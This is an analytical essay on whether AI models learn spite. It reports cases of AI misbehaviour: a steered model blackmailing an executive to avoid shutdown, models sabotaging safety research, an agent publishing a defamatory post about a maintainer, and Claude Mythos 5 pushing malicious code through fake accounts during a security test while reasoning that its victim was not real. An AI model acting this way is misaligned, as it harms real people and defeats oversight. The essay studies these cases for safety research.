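| More "calm" | 0% |

A little added anger made the model blackmail the executive more often, but a lot made it do so less often, because it emailed the whole company about his affair instead and lost its only leverage. Blackmail is harm used as a means, since the threat might have kept the model running. The furious email, sent in a run where the model wrote "Let him BURN," hurt the executive and gained the model nothing, which is how someone with a spiteful preference might act.

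This is still weak evidence of a wish to harm. The researchers had added far more anger than the model would normally have, and strongly suppressing calm also led it to expose the affair, so poor planning may explain much of the result. But it shows that the model's concept of anger includes not just angry words but also the tendency of angry people to hurt someone when they have nothing to gain.

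In some of the model's training tasks, the anger vector became active when the model refused a harmful request, such as one for a product designed to addict children. Anger at wrongdoing probably helped human ancestors deter cheats. The model seems to have copied this moral side of anger as well as the destructive side.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story, and they don't persist like a human mood. A model could still hold a grudge within a conversation, because it can look back at the earlier text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in animals reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas these vectors only alter the output. This difference is a good reason to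 doubt that the model has emotions in the biological sense, but blackmail by the model would harm the victim just as much without them.

### Is it only imitation?

A model playing a hostile character can still do real damage if it has access to email or a company's code. Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a working codebase.

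Imitation also gives later training hostile behavior to reinforce. Reward can't reinforce an act that a model never tries, but if a model has learned from human text to respond with sabotage one time in a thousand, sabotage will turn up about ten times in 10,000 attempts. If those attempts score well, training will make sabotage more common, turning a copied habit into selfish harm that raises the model's reward.

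Something similar happened when OpenAI's researchers rewarded models for wrong answers and the models began to misbehave broadly. Some of them wrote in their reasoning about adopting a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and contains no persona to copy, so the persona must have come from what the models had learned before.

These results also show that Krier's observation is incomplete, because a bored user hasn't begun a story about a rogue AI. Arguably, the fine-tuning began the story and the model is still continuing it, but the user can no longer avoid the hostility by writing a more neutral prompt. The model's text also doesn't always reveal what is happening. When Sofroniew and colleagues increased desperation during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated far more often, but its reasoning sometimes remained composed.

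Drexler is right, however, that these habits can be easy to change. The OpenAI researchers took a model that had become misaligned from insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

But a habit that depends on context can also be hard to find. Evans's group fine-tuned a model on recipes that included something poisonous only when they contained seafood. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question was about the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The group also found that several common remedies, including further training on good examples, made models look safe in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned in contexts that resembled the original training.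 OpenAI's 0.1% result may therefore be less reassuring than it looks.

### Adding and removing text about hostile AI

If models learn how to behave from characters in text, stories about murderous computers might make them behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of it. The other two received the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

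Each test question described a situation and offered a safe action and a harmful one. Some questions closely matched the artificial documents, and others came from a textbook that the team had kept out of those documents. The table shows the share of harmful choices before any assistant training.

| Training text | Questions matching the documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
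| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples clearly helped, even on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples hurt is much weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The added documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. The filter lowered the rates, but it removed neutral discussion of AI along with the hostile stories, so the result doesn't show which removal mattered.

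All four models were then trained as assistants in the same way. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target that behaviour.

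OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. The model was trained on the documents after pre-training, then trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems. On the original multiple-choice questions, good documents still gave better results than bad ones, though the gap was smaller. In most conversation tests, the model behaved similarly with either kind of document, and at least as well as with none. When the model worked as an agent, the documents made no significant difference on average.

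OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion, so a larger amount might have had more lasting effects. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added only in the last tenth of training. For now, neither experiment gives much reason to think science fiction about evil machines is making AI systems hostile.

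Both experiments varied what models learned about AI, not about people. No one appears to have trained a large model on text without human anger and revenge. Such a model would probably struggle to understand an angry customer. A developer who wanted less vindictive behaviour would have to accept that weakness or, as Macé and colleagues propose, filter only the demonstrations that teach the assistant how to act.

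### Whose spite do models copy?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues call evil "ubiquitous online" and suggest that this is why its vector appears so early, while the humour vector barely appears by the end of pre-training. They didn't measure how common evil is online, and no one seems to have counted how often people are spiteful compared with how often they write about spite.

Human text could overstate or understate how hostile people are. Novels and news reports dwell on conflict, and peaceful events seldom make a story. But people also have good reason to keep quiet about petty malice. In the online game run by Watson and colleagues, 8.4% of players paid to lower a stranger's score, and few of them would probably write about it afterwards.

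The total amount of spite in a model's training text may matter less than the situations in which it appears. The network in the earlier example learned that revenge follows 30% of betrayals. If betrayed people retaliate only 5% of the time, but writers prefer to write about those who do, the network will still learn the 30% rate in the text. In the games run by Claessens and colleagues, the most common strategy was never to punish, and novelists probably write less about people who behave that way.

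The hostility researchers have found inside models also looks more like fiction than everyday spite. The pages that Vetter and colleagues retrieved included many blogs and opinion pieces, but also fan sites describing fictional characters. When they strengthened one feature, the model wrote, "One world, one people, all worshipping me." Very few hostile people talk like that. Models seem to have learned, at least in part, how people imagine and perform malice. They may have learned everyday spite too, but researchers are unlikely to find it by asking a model what it would do as ruler of the world.

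## Telling the sources of a hostile act apart

An AI agent that deletes another agent's file might be clearing an obstacle, acting like a saboteur in a story, or trying to make the other agent fail as an end in itself. One way to tell which is to change the setup so that deleting the file doesn't benefit the agent. The table lists three others.

### What each explanation predicts

| Why the agent does harm | If harm no longer helps it | If its character or the story changes | If there is no audience and no future | If the victim is only a dummy |
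|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to a goal | Stops | Little change | Stops if the aim was to deter | Continues if it still helps |
| Imitation | Continues if the character would | Changes too | Depends on the character | Depends on the character |
| Spiteful preference | Continues unless the cost is too high | Little change | Continues | Stops |

An agent that only wants a file gone doesn't care whose file it is, but a spiteful agent wants somebody to lose, so it gains nothing by deleting a file that belongs to nobody.

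An agent can also do harm by mistake. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict. An agent that copied this error might hurt a rival because it wrongly believed it would benefit. This would look like spite until someone explained the rules to the agent.

A hostile act can have more than one source. For example, if training rewards a habit of sabotage copied from human text, the habit may last after it has stopped being useful. The hardest case to classify is a model playing a spiteful character. While it stays in character, it will accept a loss to hurt others even in private, just as an agent with a spiteful preference would. If the model plays that character in nearly every conversation, the difference between the role and a real preference hardly matters in practice.

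Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, judge why a model misbehaved in a simulation by looking at what it appeared to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved when they changed the scenario slightly. They treat the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the act. Changing the scenario is the most useful of these checks because it doesn't depend on the model's account.

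### Language models in economic games

Economic games seem ideal for such tests because the experimenter can set how many points a player must spend to harm a rival. If each point spent destroys r of the rival's points, a player will spend points whenever s, the weight it puts on the rival's loss, is greater than 1/r. A model that spends points when each one destroys three of the rival's, but not when each destroys only two, behaves as if s were between 1/3 and 1/2. A model that spends them when each destroys two, but not when each destroys ten, has no stable preference of this kind and is probably responding to something in the wording.

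In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to make the proposer lose $8. A player whose s (the weight they put on the other's loss) is above 0.25 would reject the offer, but so would a player who is punishing unfairness. To distinguish the two, the experiment also needs to let players hurt proposers who have been fair.

Giving up points is a sacrifice only for a player who wants them. The people in the online game run by Watson and colleagues could exchange their points for money, but a language model gets nothing for its points once training is over, so giving some up may not be a sacrifice. Experimenters should first check that the model consistently picks more points over fewer when nobody else is affected. In *neuralFOMO*, Qwen-3-30B gave up points to lower its opponent's score. This could be spite, but a model that took the aim of the game to be finishing ahead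 would have done the same.

Comparing models with people is also difficult. In that online game, 8.4% of the 346 people paid to lower a stranger's score. Running one model 346 times would not give a comparable figure, because the people were separate individuals and the runs would all sample the choices of a single system. If the model lowered the score in 8.4% of runs, that figure would estimate its chance of giving a hostile answer each time, not the share of spiteful individuals in a group.

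Models may also be repeating the many accounts of these games in their training text. A model that rejects a low offer may be repeating the usual human result, and one that accepts it may be repeating the solution from economic theory. An experimenter can check by keeping the game's structure and changing everything else, for example by turning the ultimatum game into a dispute between two programs over 37 hours of server time. If a model rejects a 20% share in the familiar version but accepts it in the disguised one, the familiar wording probably caused the rejection.

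Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4 kept defecting for the rest of the game after the other player defected once, even if that player went back to cooperating. This behavior could come from a grudge, from the higher score that defecting earns in every round against a partner who cooperates, or from writing about the game, where endless retaliation is a standard strategy. To test for a grudge, an experimenter would need a partner against whom forgiving scored more, and would have to make sure the model could identify forgiving as the higher-scoring choice.

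The last round of a public goods game with punishment is a cleaner test, because punishing then can't improve anyone's later behaviour. A model that punishes free-riders in that round may still be copying people, who do it too. Punishing the most generous player then would be harder to explain as deterrence, though some people also do that. Results also depend on the instructions, as they did in *The AI in the Mirror*, so a result from one set of instructions is weak evidence of what a model prefers.

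### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires that a human who understands the change be involved. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched his past work and personal information and published a post, with some invented details, accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice.

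Lynch and colleagues read the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, which would make the harm a means to an end. The post did argue that code should be judged on its merits. Müller and colleagues cite an article about an AI agent that "blackmailed" a developer, apparently this agent, as evidence that deception gives AI leverage over people. But "blackmailed" is the wrong word, because the agent published the damaging material at once instead of withholding it until Shambaugh gave in. Publishing gave up much of whatever leverage the agent had. It could still have been trying to shame him, but Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual.

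Imitation explains the form of the post better. The post reads like many human posts about online disputes, with a gatekeeper, a hidden motive and an appeal to readers to take sides. Shambaugh had turned the agent away partly for being an AI, a strong cue for a story about discrimination. The agent also had a character to play. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets owners give an agent a personality in a text file. It described itself as having a "relentless drive" to improve research software, and a character like that might well take rejection badly.

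A person could also have been behind the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as AI. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to software without help. He apologised and said he had not commissioned the post or read it before it appeared. He had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack, but Shambaugh had also thought it unlikely that a person had ordered it.

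There is little evidence of a spiteful preference. The agent apologised and went on offering code to other projects, whereas a lasting grudge would have led to further attacks with nothing to gain. The apology is weak evidence against spite, though, because such a character would also write one after a public backlash. The operator also rotated between several AI models, so the model that apologised may not have been the one that wrote the attack. In such a system, a grudge might persist in the agent's notes rather than in any model. The agent's second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back", and if an agent keeps notes like that, a different model could read them later and resume the quarrel.

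Whether the agent was only playing a character matters for prevention. A new personality file might be enough to stop an agent that was, but it would do little about a preference that the model brought to every character. Shambaugh argues that the distinction is irrelevant because a burglar does the same damage whether he is a career criminal or trying out the lifestyle, and he is right about the damage.

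Researchers could look for the source of the hostility by rerunning the agent from the moment of rejection and changing one thing each time. They could have the maintainer reject the code because of a bug, make the personality file describe someone patient, or remove the agent's ability to publish. If the hostility vanished when the file changed, imitation would be the most likely cause.

### A security test that reached real people

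The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran experiments of this kind after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. In that test, AISI had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

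In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code and that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test setup gave the model a reason to look for unusual routes. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the task incorrectly, leaving it without an apparent solution. The testers had also assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told not to manipulate people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI still didn't know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

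Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to answer that question for AISI. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue on a simulated internet, so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would do harm.

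With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the statements didn't reduce the attacks, and the model continued the attack in every run even with 16 of them. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The instruction therefore stopped 88% of the attacks, while information about the victim stopped none. This pattern fits an agent pursuing a task with little regard for whoever is in the way. But a spiteful agent would also have kept attacking a real person, so the rate alone doesn't rule out malice. The rate also couldn't have shown a preference for attacking real people, because it couldn't rise above 100%.

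The model's mistakes are better evidence. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they concede their evidence is indirect.

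An agent that wanted to hurt someone, or was completely indifferent to doing so, would have no need to argue that there was nobody to hurt. The excuses suggest that training had given Mythos 5 some tendency to avoid harming people, and that it reasoned its way around this tendency when the task required it.

The model was also not attacking anyone when it answered the team's questions, so its answers don't show that it considered the victim's interests during an attack. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many attacks, the model doesn't seem to have considered the victim's loss at all, whereas a spiteful agent would attack in order to cause that loss.

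The team also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
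| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but a more skilled model with the same priorities might have overcome the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Attacking a target one believes to be fake is poor evidence of malice, but Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such attacks seriously. Mythos 5 also wrote that a person was fabricated when that person was real.

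Anthropic's newer models attacked far less, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognizing a test. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in the newer models' runs.

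Imitation probably contributed to the method. Security writing contains many accounts of people using false identities to gain trust, and a hacking contest is a natural cue for such tricks. But the model's aim seems to have come from its task. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the protected data halfway through, which would make the attack useless. If the model stopped pressing the maintainer at once, the attack was a means of getting the data. If it continued, habit or spite would become a serious possibility. AISI varied what the model knew about the victim, but the data remained out of reach.

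### Does spite come with other dark traits?

In 2014, the psychologist David Marcus and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures spitefulness. Among students and other adults, those who scored high also tended to be more aggressive, callous and manipulative, and less prone to guilt.

A model that learned spite from human text should show the same pattern, much as models trained to give bad advice about cars went on to recommend crime. A questionnaire would be a poor test, because a model could reproduce the human correlations simply by having learned how such people describe themselves. Researchers would do better to fine-tune many copies of a model in different ways and see whether the copies that accept a loss to hurt others are also the ones that deceive and cheat.

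If spite came from competitive training, there is less reason to expect other bad traits alongside it. An agent rewarded for lowering its rivals' scores might come to value their losses without becoming dishonest or callous in anything else, because its training never linked those traits to spite. Mythos 5 was both deceptive and harmful, but it used deception to carry out its attack, so this doesn't show that the two traits go together in the model.

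This affects how developers could look for spite. Lying and cheating turn up often enough in ordinary tests to measure, but a model rarely has the chance to hurt someone at a loss to itself. If these traits go together, a model that seldom lies is also less likely to be spiteful. But if competition can produce spite without the other traits, a model could pass every test of honesty and still accept a loss to make a rival lose.
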